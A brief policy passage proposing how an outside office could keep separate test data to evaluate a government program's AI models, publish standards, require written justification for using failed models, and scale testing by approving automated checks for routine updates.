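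A sensible arrangement would let the program test its model every day with shared data, while an outside office kept separate test data for occasional use. The outside office would publish the standard in advance, or give it to Congress if it was secret, and would not tell the company which items its model got wrong. Officials who wanted to use a model that had failed would have to sign a written explanation.

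The reduced test office could not judge every update to every model. It could approve automated tests for routine updates and run its own trials only when officials want to give a model more authority, such as by moving it from office work to advising on targets.
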